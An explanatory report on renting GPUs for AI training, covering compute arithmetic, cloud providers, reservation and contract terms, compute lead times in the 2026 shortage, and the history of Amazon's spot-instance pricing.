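# Renting GPUs for AI training: access speed, scale and cost since 2010

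## What is rented, and what a compute lead time is

Renting a GPU means paying a company for time on a chip that the company owns, houses, powers and repairs. GPUs (graphics processing units) do many calculations in parallel, which AI training requires. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job, and people often use "GPU" to include them. The alternative to renting is to order the chips, wait for delivery and find a data centre to put them in. Large companies rent too. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that estimates how much computing power, or "compute", AI developers have.

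### What a training run does with its GPUs

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. The GPUs work through the training text in batches. For each batch, they compute the model's predictions, compare them with the actual text, and calculate the gradients, which give the direction to move each parameter to reduce the error. They then update the parameters before starting the next batch.

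A large model does not fit on one chip. Nvidia's H100, the GPU that much of the rental market still uses to quote prices, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each fill 810 gigabytes, or more than ten H100s, and training also needs a lot of memory for intermediate results. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the usual ways to divide the work: give each group of GPUs a full copy of the model and a share of the batch, put successive layers on different GPUs, or split the calculations within a single layer across GPUs. Meta combined all three on 16,384 H100s.

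All of these divisions require the GPUs to exchange data constantly. A server typically holds eight GPUs, which can exchange data with each other at hundreds of gigabytes per second. Between servers, the speed drops to tens of gigabytes per second, even with special networking equipment. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), for example, describes clusters with links of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. Engineers therefore keep the heaviest traffic inside the server and arrange the rest so that GPUs calculate while data is in transit.

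Each update also has to wait until every GPU has finished its part, so one slow or broken chip holds up all the others. Avraham and colleagues note that the Llama 3 405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta could recover because it had spare servers and saved copies of the half-trained model (checkpoints) to restart from.

A cluster is a set of GPU servers on a network fast enough for them to train one model together, so 1,000 scattered GPUs are not a 1,000-GPU cluster. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) includes a calculation for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, on machines with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Sending and receiving one 32-bit gradient per parameter would take about eight days per update. DeepSeek-V3 went through roughly 235,000 updates, so the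 run would last about 5,000 years.

That figure assumes the naive method, but machines can avoid much of the problem by making many updates on their own before they synchronise and by compressing what they send. Avraham and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, mostly consumer GPUs on internet connections, at 63 percent of the efficiency of a centralised H100 run. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a 72-billion-parameter model, also trained over ordinary internet links, that was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size, though the comparisons were not fully controlled. But at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs used about a thousandth of the compute behind frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4.

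Anyone who wants to train a large model in the ordinary way therefore has to rent the network along with the chips. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) lists the network as the biggest cost in a cluster after the servers themselves. This network is separate from the one that connects the servers to storage and the internet, and it needs careful configuration. Patel and Nishball found that without the right software, each GPU sends data at 80 gigabits per second on a link built for 400. The most common cluster sizes among the newer GPU clouds in 2024 were 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 GPUs. A cluster can extend beyond one building if the links between sites are fast enough. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that developers had already trained several frontier models, including Google's Gemini, across more than one data centre.

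### GPU-hours and FLOP

Sellers price rental by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU for one hour. Eight GPUs for a day and 192 GPUs for an hour both come to 192 GPU-hours. The customer pays for each hour whether or not the GPU does useful work.

Since chips differ in speed, GPU-hours are a poor measure of how much training someone has done. Researchers instead count FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition together, and makers' specifications count the pair as two FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some software counts it as one. Two figures for the same run can therefore differ by a factor of two.

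Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give the standard way to get from one unit to the other:

total FLOP = number of GPUs × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

The peak speed comes from the maker's datasheet. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion FLOP per second) for the 16-bit numbers common in training. Nvidia adds in a footnote that this assumes "sparsity", a mode that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and that the speed is half as high without it. Ordinary training doesn't benefit from sparsity, so the figure to use is about 989 teraFLOPS.

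Utilisation is the share of that peak that the run achieves. GPUs lose time to software overhead and to waiting for their own memory and for data from other GPUs. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Llama 3.1 reached 38 to 43 percent on H100s, a figure that *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses to convert FLOP into GPU-hours. Leaving utilisation out badly underestimates the GPU-hours needed. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of what academics can train on the hardware they have, starts from a simple estimate at 100 percent utilisation, calls that assumption unrealistic, and then measures real training speeds.

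A developer who rents one server of eight H100s for a day and gets 30 percent utilisation performs 8 × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.3 × 86,400 seconds, or about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. That is roughly 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour.

The number of GPUs matters as well as the total GPU-hours. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V3's training at around 10^24 FLOP, to the nearest power of ten. By the same formula, a single H100 at 30 percent utilisation would need more than a century for that, while 1,000 of them at the same utilisation would need under six weeks. A developer can make up for fewer GPUs by training for longer, but only to a point. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic. By then better chips and methods have usually arrived, and a developer who started later could have overtaken the run.

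### Sellers and buyers

*ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a ranking of GPU clouds by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, counted 209 providers in November 2025. The biggest are the hyperscalers, general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle that rent out GPUs alongside storage, databases and other services. Epoch AI estimates that those four and Meta owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Not all of it is for rent, since these companies also train and run their own models. Patel and Nishball found that hyperscalers charged well above the rest of the market, which they attributed to captive business customers and a habit of high margins.

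Neoclouds are younger companies that do little except rent out GPUs. CoreWeave is the largest, and Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda were the other big ones in 2024. A couple of dozen smaller firms came behind them, most with fewer than 10,000 GPUs or none yet installed. Marketplaces and brokers own no GPUs, but match other people's machines with customers and take a cut, which the customer may not be able to see. Quality varies a good deal. Users told Nanos and colleagues that renting a single machine through certain marketplaces was like playing Russian roulette, because the drivers, hardware or connections might be faulty.

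The categories overlap. In 2024 Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month at neoclouds, and according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* it rents some of that compute to its own customers. The Decoder reported that SpaceX, whose own AI lab competes with Anthropic, agreed in May 2026 to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data center, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs.

Frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, have the highest demand for compute. Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's compute in December 2025 is 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. Other chips are converted by their peak speed, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta's lab mainly use chips that their parent companies own. Frontier labs tend to sign contracts for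 several years at a time, and most other customers tend to sign shorter ones.

Smaller model developers work with hundreds or thousands of GPUs. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, describes using a cluster of 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, which would cost $2.75 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Universities and small research groups often have some hardware of their own and rent to fill gaps. For example, most of the work on *CanViT* (2026), a computer-vision model, was done on an in-house system. One set of experiments used 1,318 rented chip-hours on Google's TPUs, which cost under $800 and is about as many chip-hours as OpenAI's fleet uses in three seconds.

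### Compute lead time

A compute lead time is the time from deciding to use a given amount of compute to having it running. The definition includes the amount because a developer who can get eight GPUs this afternoon may wait months for 8,000. For a renter, the wait includes finding a seller with available GPUs, agreeing terms, reaching the start date and getting the cluster to work. The last step can be slow. When Nanos and colleagues asked cloud providers for test clusters in August 2025, they suspected many of delaying the handover for weeks, and some providers had never installed the standard job-scheduling software before.

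Renting is quick only when the seller has built capacity ahead of demand and nobody else has taken it. The first 100,000 or so GPUs of Colossus took 122 days to install, whereas a data centre of that size usually takes one to two years. Anthropic expected to be able to use the site within a month of the deal.

Epoch AI, whose estimates are usually cited on this subject, defines lead time more broadly, as the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it. It says in a footnote that the term is hard to define and that it is unclear when to start and stop the clock. Its estimates mostly cover only the time needed to get compute, which is approximately zero for renting GPUs, about half a year for buying them, and longer for building data centers to house them. Under the broad definition, even a developer with instant access to GPUs would have a lead time of months, since the model still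 has to be trained and tested. Olmo 3 took 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation. The narrower definition fits the evidence better and covers the time that renting can change directly.

"Lead" is also used in AI for how far one developer is ahead of another. The clearer term for that is capability gap, the number of months by which one developer's best model trails another's. (Epoch AI uses the word in a third sense when it writes of OpenAI's "narrow lead" over Google DeepMind in the amount of compute each had in 2025.) A university group that can rent a server within the hour has almost no compute lead time but may be years behind the frontier. Two frontier labs might both wait a year for their next data centre and release equally good models in the same week. Using "lead" in both senses tends to obscure the question of whether quick access to compute helps developers close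 a capability gap.

Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that compute lead times, the wait to get compute, had been "generally well under a year" since 2010, in part because rented compute had largely been enough for experiments and for training models close to the frontier. This combines two separate claims, one about how quickly GPUs could be obtained and one about whether the number available to rent was enough for the work. The first is now harder to support. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by April 2026 on-demand GPUs of every type had sold out and customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. A new customer that spring faced a wait of four or five months, far longer than a year earlier but still within Epoch AI's "well under a year".

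## Renting a cluster by the hour, the week or the year

How long a customer waits for GPUs depends largely on how long it is willing to commit to renting them. SemiAnalysis divides the rental market into three segments by length of commitment. Short-term rental covers on-demand machines, spot capacity (unused GPUs that the provider rents at a discount and may take back at short notice) and contracts of less than three months. Mid-term contracts run from three months to about three years, and long-term contracts run for four or five years. Contracts account for most of the spending. Epoch AI's estimate that renting takes about zero time is based on the short-term segment, where a customer can book GPUs on a website without negotiating.

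### By the hour

In on-demand rental, the provider posts an hourly price, and a customer who finds a free machine pays nothing in advance and is charged until they shut it down. The neocloud Together AI sets up whole clusters this way in minutes, and its *Together GPU Clusters* page recommends it for research teams that want to test an idea and then switch the cluster off. Some companies, such as Runpod and Lambda, set aside a lot of capacity for flexible rental. SemiAnalysis found that at many others, on-demand customers get the capacity left over from contracts.

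A customer renting on demand has no guarantee that a machine will be available. Providers rarely change the on-demand price. They lower it if too many GPUs are idle, and raise it if nearly all are in use and they expect that to continue. SemiAnalysis therefore considers the share of GPUs in use a better gauge of demand than the price. In a shortage, machines tend to become unavailable before the price rises.

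In April 2026, during a shortage, SemiAnalysis reported that customers were keeping their on-demand GPUs despite price increases, presumably because they might not be able to rent them again. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers. Even eight servers, with 64 H100s or H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory), were hard to find, and half the providers SemiAnalysis asked had sold out completely.

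Capacity was still tight in the autumn. According to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the company was reserving some capacity for on-demand customers. Engineers who discussed his remarks reported trouble getting even ordinary servers on demand, at Amazon and elsewhere. An on-demand customer may therefore wait a few minutes or indefinitely, with no date to plan around.

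Google sells a variant with a queue, called flexible start. The customer requests GPUs for a set time of up to seven days. Google starts the machines within two minutes of finding room for them and charges only for the time used. An unfilled request for a single server expires within two hours. A request for a group of servers stays open until Google fills it or the customer cancels, and the customer can ask for the whole group to start together. This suits training, since a run set up for 32 servers can't begin on 20. Google tries to put the machines close together but doesn't promise to, and the customer can't choose when the run begins.

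### By the day or week: Amazon's Capacity Blocks

A fixed-term reservation is a set number of GPUs booked for set dates. The customer knows the GPUs will be available, and the provider knows when it will get them back, so it can sell the following weeks to someone else. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls its version a Capacity Block and recommends it for work that needs GPUs for days or weeks at a time. According to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*, the buyers are mostly large organisations with big cloud budgets, which generally use the blocks for training that matters to their business.

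To book a block, the customer first enters the server type, the number of servers, the length of the booking and a range of dates. The H100 server, which AWS calls p5.48xlarge, has eight GPUs. The October 2026 version of AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* allows up to 64 servers in one block, or 512 GPUs, though not for every server type in every region. An organisation can have up to 256 servers across all its blocks on any one date, or 2,048 GPUs. AWS places the servers within each block close together on a fast network, but four full blocks don't necessarily make a single cluster of 2,048 GPUs.

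AWS then shows up to six offers. According to AWS's *Find and purchase Capacity Blocks*, a block can last from one to 14 days, or any whole number of weeks up to 26 (182 days). Customers can book a block up to eight weeks before it starts, or as little as 30 minutes before if AWS has the servers free. All blocks end at 11:30 a.m. Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so an offer may be slightly shorter or longer than the customer asked for. AWS sells the offers first come, first served, so a customer who needs a week to get the spending approved may find that the block has gone.

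The customer pays the whole price upfront. AWS takes the money between five minutes and 12 hours after the purchase, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*, and releases the block if the payment fails. The price depends on supply and demand at the time of purchase and doesn't change afterward, even if AWS raises its rates before the block starts. Discounts for committing to a certain amount of spending don't apply. The customer can't cancel, so a team still pays if its training data isn't ready on the start date.

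When the block begins, the customer has to launch the servers using the reservation's ID, because launches without it don't use the block. AWS normally caps the number of on-demand servers each account can run, but servers in a block don't count towards the cap. Customers can also schedule the launch in advance, and AWS then retries automatically if some servers fail to start.

According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, the company starts shutting down the servers at 11:00 UTC on the last day, 30 minutes before the block ends, to clean them for the next customer. It sends an automatic warning at 10:50. A training run that is still going when the shutdown begins loses everything since its last checkpoint. Customers who expect the work to take longer than planned can extend the block.

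### What two weeks on 512 GPUs cost

The largest single block, 64 servers with 512 H100s in total, provides 512 × 24 × 14 = 172,032 GPU-hours over 14 days. That is exactly an eighth of what the Olmo 3 run used.

AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed the H100 at $5.191 per GPU-hour in its US regions in August 2026. At that rate, a block of 512 GPUs for 14 days costs about $893,000, all due at the time of booking. The rate in London, Tokyo and São Paulo was $4.720, which lowers the total to about $812,000. Standard Linux is free, but Red Hat's commercial version adds up to about $40,000. The price includes about $1,300 for the last half-hour, when AWS is shutting down the servers.

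AWS scheduled its next price update for October 2026, so someone who books in December may pay a different rate. Every 10 percent change in the rate changes the bill by about $89,000. The same block would have cost about $677,000 at the rate AWS used in a worked example from March 2025, which was equal to $3.933 per GPU-hour. In 2026, AWS raised its H200 rates by about 15 percent in January, according to ITPro, and several of its rates by about 20 percent in July, according to the Miami Herald.

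### Rival reservations

Google's nearest equivalent is a calendar booking. The customer looks up free capacity, which Google shows up to 60 days ahead for GPUs and 120 days ahead for TPUs, and sends a request, which Google approves or rejects within a minute. According to the November 2026 version of Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode*, each request can cover up to 80 GPU servers (640 GPUs, at eight per server) or 1,024 TPUs, for one to 90 days. A GPU booking has to start at least 87 hours after the request, and a TPU booking at least six hours after.

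Google charges from the start date, so the customer keeps their money for longer than at Amazon. But according to Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing*, the rate is the one in effect while the machines are running, so customers pay more if the price rises after they book, whereas Amazon's customers lock in the rate when they book.

Google lets customers cancel a booking if the start date is more than 30 days away, or within 24 hours of approval if the start date is at least four days away. A GPU booking made at the shortest possible notice, 87 hours, therefore can't be cancelled.

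In September 2026 Google charged $41.60 an hour in calendar mode for a server with eight H100s. At that rate, 64 servers for two weeks would cost about $895,000, within $2,000 of the price of the Amazon booking. Flexible start was about 8 percent cheaper, at $38.32 an hour, but a 14-day run would have to stop after seven days and join the queue again.

Neoclouds offer larger clusters, on terms that vary more. Lambda's *Self-serve supercomputers*, last updated in October 2026, advertises clusters of 16 to more than 2,000 GPUs for two weeks to a year. The GPUs are either H100s or B200s, the latter from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The smallest B200 booking, 16 GPUs for two weeks at $9.86 per GPU-hour, costs about $53,000. Although Lambda calls the clusters self-serve, its B200 price list directs customers to its sales team.

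In July 2024, by contrast, Lambda sold clusters by the week, starting at $12,069 for 16 GPUs, and promised "No human in the loop" in *On-demand, datacenter-scale AI compute*. Lambda still has instructions for reserving a cluster through its website, so the sales team may not handle every order. Setting up a cluster can also require staff. When Nanos and colleagues tested Lambda's software for managing jobs on a cluster, a Lambda engineer had to set it up.

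Together AI rents reserved clusters for three to 180 days at a discount to its on-demand rate, and charges for the whole period upfront. It advertises reservations of eight to more than 4,000 GPUs. Customers can combine reserved and on-demand GPUs in one cluster, for example to add servers for a busy week. The company bills any use beyond the reservation at the on-demand rate, according to Together AI's *Billing & pricing*.

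| Product | Largest booking | Length | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Capacity Blocks | 512 GPUs per block; 2,048 across blocks | 1–14 days, then whole weeks up to 182 days | From 30 minutes to 8 weeks |
| Google calendar, GPUs | 640 GPUs | 1–90 days | At least 87 hours |
| Google calendar, TPUs | 1,024 TPUs | 1–90 days | At least 6 hours |
| Google flexible start | Up to the customer's quota | Up to 7 days | No set date; starts when capacity is free |
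| Lambda clusters | More than 2,000 GPUs | 2 weeks to 1 year | Arranged with the sales team |
| Together AI, reserved | More than 4,000 GPUs | 3–180 days | Minutes, if GPUs are free |

The figures for Amazon and Google are limits on what a customer may request, and those for the neoclouds come from advertising, so none of them shows that the GPUs are available on a given day. Google rejects a request if the chosen zone, a group of its data centres, has too few machines, and an Amazon customer may find no offers. Together AI has a form for customers who can't find the GPUs they need.

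### How the terms have changed since 2025

In 2025 Epoch AI cited the booking rules of the time to support its estimate that lead times were near zero. AWS let customers reserve 512 GPUs for up to two weeks at first and extend the reservation later. Google let them reserve up to 1,024 TPUs and required between six hours and three days of notice.

The two-week limit dated from the launch of Capacity Blocks, when AWS sold them for one to 14 days, and was already out of date. In November 2024, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions* (2024) announced blocks of up to six months that could start within minutes. The maximum size of a block is still 64 servers, so in principle a customer could already get 13 times as many GPU-hours from one booking as Epoch AI's description implies. Renting the maximum of 2,048 GPUs across blocks for the full 182 days would cost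 about $46 million at the August 2026 rate. Epoch AI assumed that developers could simply rent only when the cost was below $30 million.

Google's limit for TPUs hasn't changed either, but Google Cloud now takes calendar bookings for GPUs as well. In June 2025 it described them for TPUs only. Together AI's self-service clusters have grown the most. Its 2025 preview, described in *GPU Clusters*, offered eight to 64 GPUs for three to 90 days, and customers had to apply for access. Lambda, by contrast, has raised its minimum from one week to two.

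The booking rules are mostly at least as generous as in 2025, so they can't explain why GPUs became harder to get. GPUs were scarce in 2026 because providers had too little capacity left to sell under those rules. Judging lead times by the published limits alone would wrongly suggest that renting had become easier.

### Three months to three years

Customers usually have to negotiate longer rentals. At Google this begins at 90 days, and Google Cloud's *Capacity overview* directs customers who want a longer reservation to their account team. According to Google Cloud's *Reserve capacity through your account team*, the customer tells the team which machines and how many they want, and Google drafts a reservation. The customer checks and submits the draft, and Google approves it immediately because the two sides have already agreed the terms. Google delivers the machines on the agreed date,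 and the customer pays for the whole period whether or not they use them.

Neoclouds also negotiate with each customer and rarely publish their prices. Most large neoclouds want contracts of at least a year and prefer two or three, according to SemiAnalysis. AI startups and smaller AI labs mostly sign for one to three years. One-year contracts attract customers other than AI labs, as well as large buyers that need a little extra capacity, so SemiAnalysis treats the one-year market as the most sensitive sign of a shortage. SemiAnalysis has an unusually close view because it surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month and arranges some deals itself, but it also sells data on this market.

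Customers who commit for longer are guaranteed a cluster for the whole term and usually pay a much lower rate. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis put a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 per GPU-hour, less than half of Amazon's August rate for Capacity Blocks.

Rental terms depend on whether the provider or the customer needs the deal more. Until late 2025, neoclouds had spare GPUs and competed to rent them out before newer chips made them less attractive. By April 2026, they could ask for larger upfront payments and longer contracts, and choose start and end dates that suited their own schedules.

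The terms seem to have become stricter since. Stevens (2026), in *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*, quotes Aran Khanna, chief executive of the startup Archera, who said in December that customers had to sign for two years, accept a minimum payment and pay 25 to 30 percent upfront to get B300s, a newer Blackwell chip. Archera sells insurance on such commitments, so Khanna has a reason to stress this. But SemiAnalysis also reported in April that some AI companies were agreeing to prepay more than 20 percent, which had been unusual in deals of four years or more. If Khanna's account is typical, similar prepayments had reached two-year contracts by the end of the year.

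Prepayments of this size can shut out a small developer. Two years of 512 GPUs at $2.35 an hour would cost about $21 million, so a prepayment of 25 to 30 percent would be $5 million to $6 million, about six to seven times the price of the two-week block. A B300 contract would presumably cost more.

The customer also risks being left with outdated chips. Khanna pointed out that new GPUs and new versions of Trainium come out every year, while a contract fixes the payments for up to three years. With Archera's insurance, the customer commits to more in exchange for a bigger discount. Archera keeps part of the discount as its premium and covers the cost of whatever the customer doesn't use.

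A customer who renews a mid-term contract doesn't wait for a cluster, but a new customer may have to. In early 2026 renewals were common, and some customers extended their H100 contracts through 2028. Large AI labs were among those renewing, so fewer old clusters came back on the market. In April, new customers who wanted Blackwell GPUs faced lead times into June or July. Two or three months is a long delay for a startup, but shorter than the half-year that Epoch AI estimates for buying GPUs.

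### Four or five years, for whole data halls

The longest deals run for four or five years, most often five, and the buyers are mainly the large AI labs. The parties measure a deal's size in megawatts of electrical power, because power limits how many GPUs a building can hold. SemiAnalysis describes deals of 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 of the Blackwell GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 systems, and some larger ones. Renting 24,000 GPUs for five years comes to about 1.05 billion GPU-hours, over 6,000 times as many as in the two-week block of 512 GPUs.

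A lab that signs a long-term deal with a neocloud has a large say in the design of the cluster, including the network and storage. It also often rents "bare metal", meaning machines without the provider's own software, because its engineers can get more out of the hardware that way. The neocloud deals with one customer instead of dozens and can use the contract to raise money. If the lab has agreed to five years of payments, a lender can give the neocloud a five-year loan to pay for the hardware. The lab still has to pay the agreed price if the GPUs' market value falls.

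Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract in the lab's place and resells the compute to the lab. Lenders trust a company like Microsoft to pay, so the neocloud gets a cheaper loan. The hyperscaler earns a share of the revenue without building anything.

The upfront payment in these deals used to be a smaller share than the 20 percent or more that some customers accepted in 2026. Even with the larger upfront payment, a lab can get tens of thousands of GPUs without paying for them all at once, as it would if it bought them with its own money. In exchange, it must keep paying for years, and Nvidia will have released newer chips well before the contract ends.

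Customers renting at this scale may have to wait for a data centre to be built. At Amazon's conference in December 2026, Matt Wood, the AI and technology chief of AWS, said that the time from signing a lease to having a site ready had fallen from about 30 months to about 12, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target*. The wait also depends on how much capacity other customers have already reserved. A month earlier, Jassy had said that Amazon's large committed capacity was largely sold out through 2027, with part of 2028 already allocated. A lab seeking a large new commitment from AWS that November would therefore mostly have had to wait until 2028, more than a year away. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 was much faster because the data centre already existed.

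## Spot prices and GPU marketplaces

Even a provider with plenty of contracts has some GPUs idle at any moment, and many providers rent these out at a discount as spot capacity. The provider can take back a spot machine while a customer is using it, which is called preemption.

A provider that offers machines on demand has to keep some running and free for the next customer. *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* (Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues, 2013) describes spot customers as a good way to use this spare capacity. Scheduling also leaves machines idle. On research supercomputers, up to 10 percent of servers can sit unused because the next job in the queue needs more servers than are free, according to *MalleTrain* (Ma, Foster and colleagues, 2024). A cloud company has much the same problem when one large reservation ends a few days before the next begins.

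A provider can't sell an unused hour once it has passed, so almost any price is better than none. But if it cut prices for everyone until all its machines were full, it would have none left for the next full-price customer, and its existing customers would pay less. Keeping the right to take discounted machines back lets the provider free them for full-price customers. It also limits the lost revenue, because many customers can't risk losing a server at short notice and so keep paying the full rate.

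### Amazon's auction

Amazon was the first cloud provider to sell spare capacity like this, starting on December 14, 2009, the date of AWS's *Amazon Web Services Announces Spot Instances for Amazon EC2* (2009). AWS's introductory blog post, *Amazon EC2 Spot Instances*, describes a system in which customers bid for machines by naming a type, a region, a quantity and the most they would pay per hour. Amazon compared the bids with its unused capacity and set one spot price for each type of machine in each region. It started machines for customers who had bid at least that price and shut down the machines of those who had bid less. Everyone paid the spot price, whatever they had bid.

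The spot price was the highest losing bid, according to Chelupati and Pary's later AWS blog post, *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model*. If Amazon had three spare servers and five customers bid 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 cents, the top three would each get a server and pay 30 cents. If a full-price customer then took one of those servers, the 40-cent bid would lose, so the price would rise to 40 cents and that bidder would lose the machine.

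Customers could ask Amazon to restart their machines when the price fell again, or to start and stop a group of machines together. In *Expanding the Cloud* (All Things Distributed, 2009), Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, advised them to save their work regularly so they could continue from the last saved state. Scientists at Pfizer ran the essential calculations for their protein modelling on ordinary machines and the optional ones on spot machines, and did fewer optional ones when their bids were too low.

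Amazon billed by the full hour but waived the last, unfinished hour if a price rise ended the rental. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues found that customers could exploit this rule in early 2010, when prices changed on a partly predictable schedule. A customer who waited 31 minutes after a change and bid exactly the current price had about a 25 percent chance of losing the machine to a price rise, after an average of 45 free minutes. By February 2011 Amazon had closed the loophole in its largest region by making the timing of price changes close to random.

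### Whether the prices came from bids

Amazon published its spot prices but not its method for setting them. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues at the Technion in Israel tried to infer the method from 64 price histories, mostly from between November 2009 and July 2010. The histories covered eight types of machine, none of them GPU servers, in four regions with two operating systems.

For each history, they calculated how often a given bid would have been high enough:

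availability of a bid = time during which the spot price was at or below the bid ÷ total time

The graphs of this measure all had the same shape. Availability rose in a straight line across a narrow band of prices, and the line usually ended above 95 percent availability. If customers' bids set the prices, the graphs should vary irregularly between markets, since customers in Virginia and Singapore want different things. As fractions of the on-demand rate, the price bands for Linux machines in California, Ireland and Singapore coincided, while Linux machines in Virginia shared a different band.

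Independent bidders would be unlikely to produce such a pattern. They would also have to be bidding badly, because customers who raised their bid to just above the band would almost never lose the machine. The researchers considered collusion among customers but rejected it because the colluders would have needed a sizable share of all 64 markets.

They concluded that Amazon was setting a hidden reserve price, a minimum below which it ignored bids, and changing it at random. In one set of histories, a simple formula reproduced the changes:

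next change = −0.7 × last change + random noise

Each price change tended to reverse most of the previous one, and the noise was proportional to the width of the price band. The same parameter values fitted seven of the eight machine types in that set. The researchers then simulated an auction using tasks recorded on real computing systems. A random reserve price reproduced the straight line and the bend at the top, while a fixed one produced jagged curves that looked nothing like Amazon's.

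The researchers also tested whether spot prices followed the working week, as use of three IBM clouds did, but found no weekly pattern in the prices they checked. They estimated that prices stayed inside the artificial band 98 percent of the time on average, and that real bids probably set them only in the other 2 percent.

This evidence is circumstantial, since Amazon didn't reveal its method, but it is strong. The band later vanished, which supports it. By October 2011 one of the prices the researchers tracked was constant for almost the whole month, which would fit an auction with a fixed minimum and few serious bidders. They suspected that Amazon usually had more spare capacity than customers wanted. If so, early spot customers were competing mainly with an algorithm and could learn very little from the price about how scarce the machines were.

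### What changed in 2017

Amazon ended the bidding on November 28, 2017. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot introduces new pricing model* (2017), prices would adjust gradually to long-term trends in supply and demand. Customers pay the current price. They can still set a maximum, which defaults to the on-demand price, but a higher maximum no longer gives them priority.

Before the change, a customer could lose a machine because somebody else had bid more. *Bamboo* (Thorpe, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this preemption by price from preemption for lack of capacity. A customer can avoid the first by agreeing to pay up to the on-demand rate, but no bid protects against the second, because the provider wants the machine back. Under the current rules, most of the remaining risk comes from lack of capacity. In *Spot Instance interruptions*, AWS also lists price as a reason for taking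 back a machine, and warns that customers who set a maximum price will lose their machines more often.

The old auction had been meant to raise the price when machines were scarce. Now customers can't judge the risk from the price, which *KubePACS* (2026) describes as stable and no longer tied to current availability. AWS and Microsoft instead publish a score from one to three for how likely a request is to succeed, which depends on the size of the request. In a 24-hour test with requests for 50 machines, the types with a high score for 50 delivered nearly all of them, and *KubePACS* warns against relying on a high score for just one machine. Rackspace, a smaller cloud company, went back to auctions in 2024, according to its *History of Spot Instances*.

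Google's and Microsoft's versions work much like Amazon's current one, but with less warning. AWS gives two minutes' notice, according to AWS's *Spot Instance interruption notices*, unless the customer has chosen hibernation, which begins at once. Google allows up to 30 seconds for shutting down. Google Cloud's *Spot VMs* describes a preview feature that gives an extra 120 seconds' warning, which customers have to select when they create the machine. Google doesn't tell customers why it took back a particular machine. By default it also takes back spot machines with GPUs for maintenance, whereas customers paying the standard rate get an hour's notice. Its older preemptible machines always stop after 24 hours, but spot machines have no such limit.

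Microsoft Azure gives at most 30 seconds' notice before taking back a spot machine. According to *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines*, customers can choose not to have machines taken back because of price, in which case they pay the spot price or the standard price, whichever is lower. Azure doesn't automatically restart a machine it has taken back, and there may be no capacity when the customer tries to restart it.

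| Provider | Warning | Reasons for taking a machine back | What it publishes about the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2 minutes | Capacity, the customer's maximum price, or a condition in the request | Five bands, from under 5% to over 20% |
| Google | Up to 30 seconds, plus an optional 120 | Any; not disclosed for individual cases | "Generally low", varying by day and zone |
| Microsoft | Up to 30 seconds | Capacity or the customer's maximum price | Chance of losing the machine in the next hour |

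The published interruption risks are hard to compare, partly because they cover different periods. Chelupati and Pary put the average for spot machines of all types at under 5 percent over 30 days after the 2017 change. Azure's rates are hourly, and a machine with a 5 percent risk every hour has a 71 percent chance of being reclaimed within a day. Amazon also groups all machine types with rates above 20 percent into one band, according to *Simulating Dynamic Cloud Marketspaces* (2025).

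All three companies limit how many spot machines a customer may request. Microsoft has a separate quota for them, and Google recommends requesting a separate quota for spot GPUs.

### GPU discounts

Cloud companies advertise spot discounts of up to about 90 percent, and GPU discounts in 2025 were not far below that. *RLBoost* (2025) gives average prices across regions for a server with eight H100s:

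| Provider | On-demand, per hour | Spot, per hour | Discount | Spot, per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
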